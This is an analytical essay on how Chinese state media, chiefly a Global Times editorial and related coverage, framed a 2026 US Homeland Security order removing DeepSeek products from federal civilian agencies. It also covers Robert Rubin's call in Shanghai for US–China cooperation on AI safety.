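# Chinese state media on the US DeepSeek ban and the charge of preserving hegemony

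## What did the United States ban, and what is the Global Times?

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order that bars the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, from federal civilian agencies. These are the executive agencies outside defence and intelligence, such as the Treasury and State Departments. DeepSeek (Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co.) became famous in early 2025 for a cheap reasoning model that rivalled American ones. The Global Times, a daily newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party's own paper, attacked the order as an attempt to keep American dominance. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary, instead called in Shanghai for the two countries to cooperate on AI risks.

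In Chinese political language, "hegemony" is usually a term of condemnation for American power. By accusing Washington of preserving its hegemony, the Global Times is claiming that the security reasons for the ban are a cover for that motive. Judging this claim requires knowing something about what DHS ordered and about the newspaper making the accusation.

### The order

DHS printed the order as an appendix to document 2026-21447 in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices. The order is numbered 2026-01 and has a release date of 24 July 2026. Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin issued it and sent a copy to Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office. The department's general counsel, James H. Percival II, signed the Federal Register notice. *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026),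 a report by the news site Bot Mutiny, reproduces much of the order's wording.

Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a law about what the government buys. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains the procedure. Someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews public and non-public information and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Because the council may use non-public information, the published order may not include all the evidence against DeepSeek.

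Mullin's power therefore covered only the civilian agencies. Within those agencies, the order exempts national security systems and systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a closely held class of intelligence. (A law that Congress passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems.) Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

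Within those limits, agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and the exclusion extends to approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also immediately remove what they already have, unless they seek an exception. The removal requirement covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which is probably the most consequential phrase in the document. If an American company builds a coding assistant on a DeepSeek model and sells it under its own name, a civilian agency can no longer run it. The phrase plainly covers products that contain a DeepSeek model, but it is less clear whether it covers a product whose programmers merely used DeepSeek to write some of the code.

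An agency that wanted to keep a product could request an exception in writing. It had to give a "compelling justification", such as damage to a mission-critical function, and propose any other safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides these requests. Johnson (2026) writes in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, a report for the cybersecurity outlet CyberScoop, that agencies must apply 60 days in advance. The order instead sets a deadline for applying, which is "within 60 days of the issuance of this order".

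Mullin's reasons mostly concern data. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where, he argued, the law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services broad access to private companies' infrastructure. People who open an account on DeepSeek's own service give it identifying information, and the company may track them afterwards. Prompts from government employees or vendors may carry sensitive material to China, where it "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". The other reasons concern the software. The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", Mullin wrote, and he pointed to outside research that had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by a House select committee and an analysis by the security firm NowSecure. Most of these claims are about what could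 happen. Johnson observed that some of the privacy concerns would apply equally to other Chinese and American models.

Neither Johnson nor Bot Mutiny named an agency that was using DeepSeek. Some agencies had already blocked models of this kind at their own discretion, as the Commerce Department confirmed in 2025. The order may therefore have removed very little software. It may mainly affect future purchases and third-party products, where an agency does not always know which model is running.

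### Hosted service, open weights and distillation

A language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. A developer can let other people use that file in two ways, and DeepSeek does both, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. In the hosted service, a user's website, app or other software sends the prompt to the company's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer. The company sees the prompt and can keep it. DeepSeek releases most of its downloadable models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. A bank, a university or an American cloud provider can run such a model on its own machines, and the prompts stay there unless the surrounding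 software sends them elsewhere. Engineers call these models "open-weight". Chinese outlets usually prefer "open-source", which slightly overstates their openness, since a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data private.

In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke describes open weights as making the technology's "inner workings" public. This is true in that anyone can inspect the weights, but nobody can tell from them everything the model will do, so publishing them does not by itself settle worries about hidden flaws.

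DHS's reasons distinguish DeepSeek's hosted services from local copies of its models, but its commands, as Bot Mutiny reproduces them, do not. The passage on personal information refers to "DeepSeek-hosted instances", and the passage on prompts refers to DeepSeek's applications. Neither applies to an agency that runs downloaded weights on a US server. Only the sentence about malware and vulnerabilities in the models does. Yet the requirement to remove DeepSeek products makes no allowance for local copies, and the clause on third-party products would cover most of the local copies a civilian agency is likely to encounter. An agency that wanted to use a local copy would have had to request an exception, though it could have offered local hosting as a safeguard.

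Press summaries can easily blur the distinction between DeepSeek's hosted service and its downloadable models. According to Johnson, Mullin holds that DeepSeek's models store data on servers in China. The hosted service does, but a downloaded model has no connection to those servers unless someone builds one. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek itself must separately approve a model's online service and the release of its weights.

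Distillation is a separate accusation that recurs throughout the dispute. To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. The second model gains some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers often do this with their own models, but the dispute is about doing it with a competitor's. On 8 September 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" (words or pieces of words) from leading American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

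Bot Mutiny notes that the DHS order does not cite that advisory, which came out six weeks after Mullin's order. Companies and officials had been accusing DeepSeek of distillation well before July, but the risks Mullin set out, as Bot Mutiny and Johnson report them, are about spying and insecure software, not the theft of American know-how. People who defend or attack the order as a response to distillation are therefore adding a reason that DHS did not give.

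### From July to October

The order has a release date of 24 July, but DHS kept it out of public view for almost three months. DHS filed the notice on 19 October and the Federal Register published it on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Johnson dates Mullin's letter 26 June, but Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes both give 24 July, and Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also places the order in July.

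A similar delay in a second case makes this one look more routine, though the arrival of a new DeepSeek model days before the announcement invites suspicion. On 31 July DHS signed an order under the same law against Acronis, a Swiss-based maker of backup and security software, and published it 91 days later, on 30 October. The gap for DeepSeek was 88 days. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), counts the Acronis deadlines from the date of signing, which means that the time for requesting exceptions ended before the order was public. If DHS counts the same way for DeepSeek, the time for requesting exceptions to that order ended on 22 September. The one substantive difference between the orders is that agencies have 180 days to remove Acronis products but had to remove DeepSeek's immediately.

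Publishing the order still had legal effects. Under the standard contract clause that Wiley Rein describes, a DHS order of this kind applies to civilian contracts issued after the order becomes public, and to older contracts only if the agency amends them. Contractors must also check their supply chains when they learn of a new order that could affect them, and report any banned product they find in their government work within about three days. So although the ban had bound the agencies since July, it mostly began in October for the companies that sell to them.

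| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Mullin issues the DeepSeek order to civilian agencies |
| 31 July | DHS signs its order against Acronis |
| 8 September | Three US security agencies accuse DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation on a large scale |
| 22 September | Sixty days have passed since the DeepSeek order |
| 17 October | DeepSeek's new model, V4.1-Flash-1017, leads a ranking of open models for web programming, by the Global Times' account |
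| 19 October | DHS files the notice and the press reports it |
| 20 October | The Federal Register publishes the notice; two Chinese ministries object; the Global Times publishes its editorial in Chinese |
| 21 October | The editorial appears in English on the People's Daily's website |
| By 23 October | China proposes export controls on AI, which raise doubts about the future supply of its open models |
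| 30 October | DHS publishes the Acronis order |

### The newspaper

The Global Times (环球时报, Huanqiu Shibao) is a Chinese state newspaper that belongs to the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The People's Daily founded it in 1993 and added an English edition in 2009. In 2020 the US State Department designated it and several other Chinese outlets as "foreign missions", on the ground that the Chinese government effectively controls them. The Global Times earns part of its income from sales and advertising, concentrates on foreign affairs, and has a more combative tone than its parent. Hu Xijin, who edited it until 2021, argued that the paper could print bluntly what officials thought but were not free to say. That description was flattering, and foreign readers who treat every angry column as a message from the leadership may have accepted it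 too readily.

Specialists in Chinese official language pay close attention to who is speaking. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller's study of how Beijing issues warnings, grades statements by the level of authority behind them. A ministry's statement commits the government, so when the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promised on 20 October to take "all necessary measures" against actions that substantively harm China's interests, foreign governments had reason to prepare for such measures. A Global Times editorial does not commit the government, whatever its tone.

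An unsigned Global Times editorial expresses the paper's institutional position. The one on DeepSeek came out late on 20 October as 环球时报's *华盛顿徒劳地望着DeepSeek尾灯开罚单* (2026), and the next morning in English as People's Daily Online's *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026). The reprint gave the editorial a larger audience but no more authority, since the byline still reads "Global Times editorial" and a People's Daily editorial would rank much higher. The Chinese text includes among the American accusations that the models may contain malware, but the English text replaces this with the vaguer "multiple threat vectors".

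Signed opinion pieces rank lower because they give the views of an academic, a columnist or a foreign guest, and the paper can disown them even though its editors choose what to print. News stories need more care because they mix sources with different levels of authority. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) begins with official statements from the Foreign and Commerce Ministries, then turns to unnamed "Chinese experts", the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua and Xiang Ligang, the head of an industry alliance. These experts, not the ministries, argue that the ban will raise American costs. Zhang quotes no one who defends the order. Such a story is good evidence of what the ministries said and what the editors wanted readers to conclude, but not of what Chinese specialists in general think.

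### Frames

Robert Entman's 1993 article on framing provides a common vocabulary for comparing an order with an editorial. Entman, an American scholar of political communication, defined framing as selecting some aspects of an event and making them prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A text need not contain all four, and a frame can consist entirely of true statements, because framing depends on which facts the text selects.

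Mullin's order frames the issue, just as a newspaper column would. The problem is that government data may leak and government systems may be insecure, and the cause is a supplier whose servers fall under Chinese law. The judgement, which he leaves mostly implicit, is that access by the Chinese state would be hostile. The remedy is exclusion and removal. This frame leaves out the fact that American companies also collect prompts. The Global Times responded to the same notice but defined the problem as the speed at which China is catching up.

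## How did the Global Times argue its case?

The Global Times made its main case against the DHS order in the unsigned editorial of 20 October. It published the English version on its website at 9:44 that evening, and the People's Daily site later reprinted it. In the title, Washington is a traffic officer who keeps writing tickets while DeepSeek's taillights disappear up the road.

Neither the English nor the Chinese version of the editorial contains the word "hegemony" (霸权). The charge of preserving hegemony summarizes the paper's argument that American officials talk about security because China is catching up and they want to contain it. Similar wording appeared before DHS announced the order. Zhang Yiyi (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, cited Chinese experts who said the US feared for its "global technological hegemony", and *US Tug-Of-War to Slow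 AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, carried a similar interpretation in September. The editorial does not mention former US Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, who had called for joint action on AI safety in Shanghai the day before, according to 东方财富网's *美国前财政部长鲁宾：中美应高度重视AI安全并加强合作* (2026).

### The steps of the editorial

The editorial opens by noting that two days before the announcement, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 had come first among open models on Code Arena: WebDev, a public ranking of models at web programming. It scored 1,670 points, ahead of closed American models such as Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7. The English text reprinted on People's Daily Online reads, "The irony could not be sharper". But Mullin had issued the order in July, twelve weeks before that result, so he cannot have been reacting to it. The editorial itself uses the July date a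 few paragraphs later to make a different point.

The Global Times's first real argument was that Mullin's charges all rested on "may", "might" and "concerns", with no hard evidence. This applies something like the standard of a criminal trial to a preventive measure. The supply-chain law lets officials exclude a supplier because of a risk, before anything has gone wrong, and a statement about risk will naturally contain the word "may". The paper still had a fair complaint, since an official who can act on possibilities alone could exclude almost any foreign company. But it also claimed that nobody had ever found DeepSeek to pose any of the listed risks, and it ignored the research Mullin had cited on vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app.

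The Global Times next describes a pattern of Chinese companies succeeding and then being accused. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, built a competitive 5G network, and American politicians labelled it a security threat. TikTok won hundreds of millions of American users and was then called a "surveillance tool". DeepSeek trained its R1 model for about $6 million, by the paper's figure, and was then accused of distillation. Readers are meant to infer that each company's success caused the accusation.

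Much of the claim about American motives depends on this inference, but the order of events alone cannot support it. Winning many customers makes a company a stronger competitor, but it also makes the company a bigger security concern because more people depend on it. The paper offered no case that would separate these two explanations, such as a successful Chinese company that American officials banned even though its products carried no plausible security risk. Distillation also fits badly in the series, since DHS did not give it as a reason for the order.

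The Global Times then turned the accusation back on the United States. It claimed that investigators had repeatedly found "backdoors" and data breaches in American technology products, so the DHS notice looked like Washington satirising itself. The editorial named no product or incident. Even a well-documented list would show that American products share the fault, which would support stricter rules for everyone but give little reason to trust DeepSeek.

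By July, the Global Times said, the ban had been in force for nearly three months, and in that time DeepSeek had improved at reasoning, coding and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps), cut its costs, and overtaken the best American models. The paper concluded that the ban had failed. That conclusion assumes that Mullin meant to slow DeepSeek down, which is the point in dispute. If he meant to keep government data off servers in China, the test is whether agencies stopped sending it there. Whatever its purpose, the order could hardly have held back a laboratory in Hangzhou, because it bound only federal agencies and was unpublished for almost all of the three months.

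The Global Times then framed the dispute as part of a wider contest between "closed-off containment" and "open-source breakout". It argued that DeepSeek opens its models to scrutiny by users worldwide by publishing its core weights, tools and documentation, while the American technology giants keep theirs closed. The paper called such black boxes the biggest source of security risk, and concluded that Washington was contradicting itself by barring the open product in the name of security.

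This passage uses "Washington" to refer to both the American companies that chose to keep their models closed and the government department that wrote the order, without any evidence that one acted for the other. Openness also addresses only part of Mullin's case. Outsiders can examine a downloaded model for hidden malware, within limits, but this doesn't show what happens to prompts on DeepSeek's own servers. The editorial doesn't address Mullin's main worry, which was about those prompts and Chinese law.

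The paper states the motive outright only after all this, saying that the speed at which China is catching up is what "truly worries" Washington. A Global Times editorial three months earlier, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), had put the idea more bluntly, saying that some Americans believe their country must keep its lead "at all costs".

The October editorial turns quickly from Washington's motives to the harm it sees for American developers. The order reaches third-party products, and a bill in Congress would stop American companies from selling the government any software built on Chinese models. The Global Times noted that Snowflake, a data company, and Vercel, which hosts websites, have already built DeepSeek's technology into their products. It concluded that keeping such technology "out of the country" locks up American developers' own toolboxes. That describes a nationwide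 ban, but private companies remain free to use DeepSeek, as the paper's own two examples show.

In the article's last two paragraphs, the Global Times argued that Chinese companies have learned to work under pressure, by improving algorithms when they cannot buy chips and by designing their own. If the United States shuts DeepSeek out, it said, DeepSeek will become more open, and the Americans will find themselves isolated as developers in more countries take up its free models. The paper then dropped its mocking tone and said that China and the United States each have strengths and that their leaders have set up a dialogue on AI. Talking about cooperation while imposing bans erodes trust, it argued, and Washington should carry out what the leaders agreed.

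This appeal closely resembles one the Commerce Ministry made the same day. Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) reports that the ministry's statement also invoked the leaders' consensus and the AI dialogue, just before a closing vow to take "all necessary measures" to defend China's interests. Such phrases are standard in Chinese diplomacy, so the likeness shows that the writers kept to the official line, but not that anyone dictated the text. The ministry's spokesperson went further and demanded that the United States revoke the restrictions, a demand the editorial, though scornful, never makes.

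### Differences between the Chinese and English versions

The English and Chinese versions follow the same steps, but some differences affect the argument. In the English, politicians are "levelling charges on flimsy grounds", while 环球时报 accused them of convicting people by 莫须有 (*mo xu you*), roughly "perhaps there is something". Chinese readers know the phrase from the story of Yue Fei, a twelfth-century general whom the chancellor Qin Hui had put to death. Qin is supposed to have answered with these words when asked for proof of Yue's treason. The allusion, which is lost in English, suits a complaint about the word "may" and also casts DeepSeek as a loyal servant framed by a corrupt official.

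The Global Times handled the American charges more oddly. Only its Chinese text keeps the malware charge, which is a fair example of the tentative language the newspaper was attacking. The English text instead says that the model "could pose" what the newspaper quotes as "multiple threat vectors". According to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, the American wording was that the models "present multiple threat vectors", so the newspaper added the hedge itself.

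A remark by an unnamed AI adviser to the Trump administration also differs between the two versions. In Chinese, the adviser concedes that one should not keep using administrative measures to block competitors, which reads naturally as a criticism of the government. In English, the adviser says that AI companies should not seek administrative protection from competition. The English wording suggests that American companies lobbied for the ban. This is a more specific explanation of motive than any other in the editorial, and the paper offers no support for it.

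### The news story and other Chinese coverage

Zhang Weilan's news story went online at 11:37 the same night, about two hours after the English editorial. It begins with Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who opposed "overstretching the concept of national security". Mao had used almost the same sentence in March 2025, when the Commerce Department barred DeepSeek from its devices (Global Times, *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban*, 2025). That article also attributed the American decision to anxiety about China's progress, so both the official wording and the newspaper's interpretation were at least nineteen months old.

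The experts Zhang quoted focus more on money than on the race between the two countries. Ma Jihua, the telecommunications analyst, expected the order to raise AI costs substantially for agencies and their contractors. He also argued that American strategy has three parts: tighter measures against distillation, American open models to compete with the Chinese ones, and a gradual increase in the legal cost and political risk of using Chinese models, through procurement bans, limits on defence supply chains and investigations by Congress. His account of motive is more careful than the editorial's because it describes a method that others could look for in American policy. It also weakens the editorial's contrast between an open China and a closed America, since it includes American development of open models.

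Xiang Ligang, the head of the industry alliance, argued that earlier restrictions had damaged American industry without stopping the spread of Chinese technology. Zhang gave the example of Intel, the American chipmaker, which had asked the Federal Communications Commission for an exception to a ban on foreign-made advanced robots because it had found no proven domestic alternative and replacing its machines would take years. The example is evidence that a ban can hurt the country imposing it, but it applies poorly to DeepSeek. Federal agencies, unlike Intel, can choose among several strong American models, and Zhang's experts complained only that these cost more.

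Zhang gave no prices, but a later article in the same newspaper, Tao's (2026) *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $20. As evidence of demand, Zhang cited figures from the American broadcaster CNBC on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many different models. Chinese models had accounted for more than 30 per cent of American companies' tokens there every week since 8 February 2026, with a high of 46 per cent. Developers who use such a platform have already chosen to look beyond a single provider, so the share among all American companies may be quite different.

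胡定坤 (Hu Dingkun, 2026) argued the question of motive better than either Global Times text in *正听丨安全借口难掩美打压中国AI企业的真实意图*, a commentary for another state newspaper, the Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry. Hu started from the clause on third-party products, arguing that the US government goes well beyond any security need by excluding American software built on DeepSeek, and that it uses access to a large market to press American companies into dropping DeepSeek. Hu expected companies that fear further restrictions to cut back on Chinese AI in advance, and suggested that this was perhaps one of the order's deeper purposes.

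The Global Times cited Huawei to show that accusations follow success. Hu cited it, along with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and the Russian security firm Kaspersky, to show that limits on government purchases come first and wider bans and export controls later. Hu's version makes a prediction that events can confirm or refute. Including Kaspersky weakens his argument, however, because the Russian antivirus company did not challenge American technological leadership, and its case fits just as well with a general distrust of software from hostile states.

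Hu pointed out that an agency can run DeepSeek's open models on an internal network without sending any data out. This does not address Mullin's worries about the hosted service, but it is a fair objection to an order that makes no exception for local copies. Data security explains why the order covers a third-party product that forwards prompts to DeepSeek, but not why it covers one that runs downloaded weights on an American server. The editorial praises open models at length but never makes this point.

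The Global Times took a milder tone in November than in October. Tao reported on 5 November from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft were exhibiting beside Chinese companies. Tao described the DHS order in one neutral sentence that repeated its stated grounds, "supply chain, data security and other risks", and offered no rebuttal. Most of the article gives reasons to cooperate, and it mentions that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks. A business feature from an international fair serves a different purpose from an editorial written the day after an announcement, but the contrast suggests that the editorial's anger was not the paper's only position.

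### The four parts of the frame

Entman's four parts make it easier to see where the Chinese texts differ, but the editorial contains two problems. The Global Times says that Washington sees China's speed as a problem. It tells its own readers that the problem is American officials shutting out open technology on unproven charges because Washington is anxious about that speed.

| Part | Editorial | Zhang's news story | Hu's commentary |
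|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Officials exclude open technology on unproven charges | Agencies and contractors lose cheap AI tools | The order presses private companies to drop DeepSeek |
| Cause | Anxiety about how fast China is catching up | A US habit of stretching "national security" to target Chinese companies | A wish to hold Chinese AI companies back |
| Moral judgement | Absurd and hypocritical | Discriminatory and self-defeating | A deliberate smear |
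| Remedy | Dialogue under the leaders' agreement, and more openness from China | An end to politicising technology; Chinese countermeasures if harm is substantive | More open-source development by Chinese companies |

The remedies are the weakest part of all three texts. If the order has no basis, the natural remedy is to withdraw it or produce the evidence, and only the ministry asked for withdrawal. None of the texts contains a proposal that might settle Mullin's worry, such as an independent audit of DeepSeek's servers or an exemption for local copies. Making one would have meant conceding that there was a concern to address. The DHS order has a similar gap, because it sets no condition that DeepSeek could meet to have the ban lifted.

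### A ban both powerless and harmful

In its editorial, the Global Times describes the ban as both powerless and harmful, sometimes within a few lines. It says the ban has "done nothing" to slow Chinese models and has even given DeepSeek free publicity, yet damages American innovation and trust between the two governments. Both claims could be true if the ban harms Americans but not DeepSeek. Ma made roughly this point in the news story, saying that Washington can block the models inside federal agencies but cannot contain their wider use, since anyone can download them.

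The Global Times claims in its editorial that the ban is powerless against DeepSeek and that it will seriously damage American innovation. Mild versions of these claims could both be true, but the strong versions in the editorial conflict. For the ban to do serious damage to American innovation, many American developers would have to stop using DeepSeek. The order does not require that, and if only some federal offices and their suppliers stop, the damage will be modest. Hu's chilling effect would increase the damage, because companies would give up DeepSeek without being legally required to. But DeepSeek would then lose users in one of its most important foreign markets, so the ban would not be powerless, although DeepSeek might lose more influence than income because it charges nothing for downloaded weights.

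The Commerce Ministry avoided the problem by arguing only that the ban did harm. Its spokesperson said the order "seriously undermines" Chinese companies' rights and interests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ban has done nothing. The ministry had reason to stress injury because it was reserving the right to retaliate against substantive harm, while the Global Times was writing for readers who would rather hear that China is winning.

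The editorial's argument depends on the word "anxiety." DeepSeek advanced after July, and the paper called the order a sign of panic. If DeepSeek had fallen behind, the paper could have called the order successful containment. Both results would fit the alleged motive of preserving hegemony, so DeepSeek's progress is not evidence of that motive. Better evidence would have to come from how officials designed the order or what they said while preparing it. Among the Chinese texts, only Hu's examines the design closely.

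## What did Robert Rubin say in Shanghai?

On 19 October 2026, the day DHS made the DeepSeek order public, Robert Rubin called for the United States and China to work together on AI safety. His remarks only partly support the impression the timing can give, that an American elder statesman was rebuking his own government.

### The speaker and the summit

Rubin spent his early career at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and was US Treasury secretary under President Bill Clinton from 1995 to 1999. He has held no government office since and speaks as a private citizen. He is co-chairman emeritus of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

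The Bund Summit is a yearly conference on economics and finance named after Shanghai's old banking waterfront. Tsinghua University and the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank, organised the 2026 meeting, which ran from 19 to 22 October. According to 网易's *2026外滩年会* (2026), a round-up by the business magazine Caijing, several hundred officials, scholars and executives from 24 countries took part, and AI came up in nearly every session.

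Rubin sits on the summit's international advisory council. He spoke there with Huang Yiping, an economist who heads Peking University's National School of Development, for the seventh year in a row, according to *这场国际金融高端对话，AI成为“关键词”！* (2026) from the host district's news account, 上海黄浦. So this was a regular engagement, and AI was on the agenda regardless of what DHS did that day.

The fullest account of the conversation is the Securities Times (证券时报) article *罗伯特·鲁宾与黄益平对话人工智能、中美竞争与全球经济再平衡*, which Yan Lingkang wrote for another financial paper. The Securities Times belongs to the People's Daily, as the Global Times does. Rubin presumably spoke English, but the Chinese reports mostly paraphrase him in Chinese. An English version based on these reports is therefore a translation of a translation, and its exact wording is not very reliable.

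### Jobs, lending and trade

Huang raised the "Engels pause", a period of the first Industrial Revolution when workers' productivity rose sharply but their real wages stagnated. He feared that AI could raise output while weak employment and incomes held back what people could buy. Rubin agreed and added that governments usually tax labour more heavily than capital, so they would lose revenue if AI moved income from wages to profits.

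Rubin thought knowledge workers were especially likely to lose their jobs, and that many would struggle to move into other work because they lack the skills, according to *黄益平对话罗伯特·鲁宾*, a report by 亓 (Qi Ning, 2026) for the business outlet Yicai. He firmly opposed a universal basic income as the answer because work also gives people an identity and a chance to advance. He preferred to help them find jobs.

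Huang described a financial risk in which a big technology company promises to buy equipment, its suppliers borrow heavily to expand, the company breaks its promise, and investment shrinks all along the supply chain. Rubin accepted that lenders had a large exposure to AI but thought a systemic crisis very unlikely. He said that large, well-capitalised banks do most of the lending and that regional banks have largely stayed out. He conceded that some non-bank lenders had problems and that the economy would slow if enough AI companies failed.

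Others at the summit were less calm. Caijing contrasted Rubin with Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank, who warned that the failure of some AI investments could set off financial turmoil and urged officials to prepare for it. Klaas Knot, a former head of the Dutch central bank, estimated that debt financed about a third of the AI investment boom. He regarded that as a minimum because companies also have off-balance-sheet commitments. Rubin's point about strong banks does not fully answer Knot. Rubin was also a senior figure at Citigroup when the US government rescued it in 2008, which is a reason to seek other evidence that large banks are sound.

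The two men then discussed trade. Rubin blamed global imbalances on the American budget deficit, which adds to the trade deficit, and on weak consumption in China. He said higher consumption would benefit China as well as everyone else. He welcomed Chinese investment in the United States but doubted that it would do much to correct the imbalance. He argued that tariffs were counterproductive and hurt poorer households most, and that the United States would do better to remove them, except where it had reasonable concerns about supply-chain security.

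That exception is relevant to DeepSeek because Mullin acted under a law on supply-chain security. Rubin was discussing tariffs and may well think the worries about DeepSeek are unreasonable. But he accepted that a government can have legitimate reasons of this kind to restrict trade.

### AI safety

According to Qi, Rubin worried more about the safety of AI itself than about the financial risk. He said the dangers could grow quickly as open-source AI develops and as developers move towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The harms he feared included cyberattacks and other, possibly extreme, consequences. Xinhua Finance, the financial service of China's state news agency, reported that he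 considered such harm fairly likely and said the world still lacked an adequate response.

Rubin wanted the political systems of both countries to approach these risks with great care and sustained effort, and to get past their mutual suspicion. His model was nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. He argued that two governments that deeply distrust each other can still negotiate if both see that a technology could be catastrophic. Cooperation would aim first to limit the dangers, but it might also help both countries gain more from AI.

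Rubin did not propose a treaty or an institution. Xinhua Finance reported that no concrete mechanism had yet taken shape, but the Chinese wording does not make clear whether this referred to Rubin's idea or to diplomacy. If it referred to diplomacy, it was only partly right, because the two governments had agreed in September to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

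Rubin's comments on American technology restrictions on China were the closest he came to the subject of the DHS order. He expected the coming midterm elections to change domestic politics, perhaps considerably, but not to alter the direction of those restrictions soon. In the published accounts, he did not say whether the restrictions were justified. He also said that effective action on AI safety depended mainly on the executive branch, and that its current measures fell far short.

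### What the Chinese reports kept

Four Chinese reports from 19 and 20 October selected very different parts of the conversation.

| Rubin's remarks | Securities Times | Xinhua Finance | Yicai | Huangpu district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, productivity and jobs | Yes | Yes, at the end | Yes, at the start | Yes |
| Risk from lending to AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI safety as a worry | Yes | Yes, in the headline | One sentence | No |
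| Open-source AI as a source of risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US–China cooperation on AI safety | Yes | Yes, in the headline | No | No |
| Comparison with nuclear arms control | Yes | No | No | No |
| US technology restrictions | Yes | No | No | No |
| US deficits and Chinese consumption | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tariffs | Yes | No | No | No |

Xinhua Finance focused on Rubin's appeal in Shanghai for cooperation on AI safety. Qi covered his remarks on jobs, bank lending and trade, and did not mention the appeal.

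Xinhua seems to have cut most of Rubin's criticism of both governments, leaving a short, friendly article about working together. It dropped his remarks about Chinese consumption, but also his attack on tariffs and his complaint that the US executive was doing too little, both of which would have suited Beijing. A paper in the People's Daily group printed the remarks on consumption at some length, so they were not taboo.

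Zhang Weilan's news story in the Global Times on the DHS order, like the editorial, does not mention Rubin. Two weeks later, the newspaper paired the order with a call for cooperation from a different foreigner, Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a digital trust initiative at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Tao quoted her as saying that "we absolutely need constructive cooperation" and brought up the DeepSeek order in the next paragraph. Comparin was speaking in general terms, and the quotation does not refer to DeepSeek.

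### Rubin's call and the DHS order

The Securities Times account does not mention the DHS order or DeepSeek. Rubin could hardly have discussed the order, because DHS made it public only that day and Shanghai is twelve hours ahead of Washington at that time of year. Yan's article went online at 10:20 that morning, Washington time, after the conversation had ended. If Rubin spoke during the Shanghai working day, most officials in Washington had not yet started work. His silence is therefore not evidence that he approved or disapproved of the order.

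His appeal is also poor evidence of a split inside the US government. He served a Democratic president, left office 27 years ago, and disagrees with the present administration, some of whose measures he called counterproductive. *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (Shim, 2026) reports that Harris, the former Democratic vice president, made a similar appeal in Seoul five days earlier. But she is also a former official of the opposing party, so their agreement is little evidence of what serving officials think.

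Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who now holds Rubin's old job, had taken a similar line. He said that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. The administration that removed DeepSeek from its offices was thus also seeking talks. The Global Times called this combination contradictory, an argument that did not depend on Rubin's remarks.

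The DeepSeek ban and Rubin's appeal seem to conflict partly because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". The same word covers the national security that Washington cited in banning DeepSeek and the AI safety on which Rubin asked for cooperation. But Mullin was worried mainly about government data reaching China, while Rubin was worried about cyberattacks and self-improving systems that could harm both countries. A government can protect its data from a rival and still negotiate with that rival about a danger they share.

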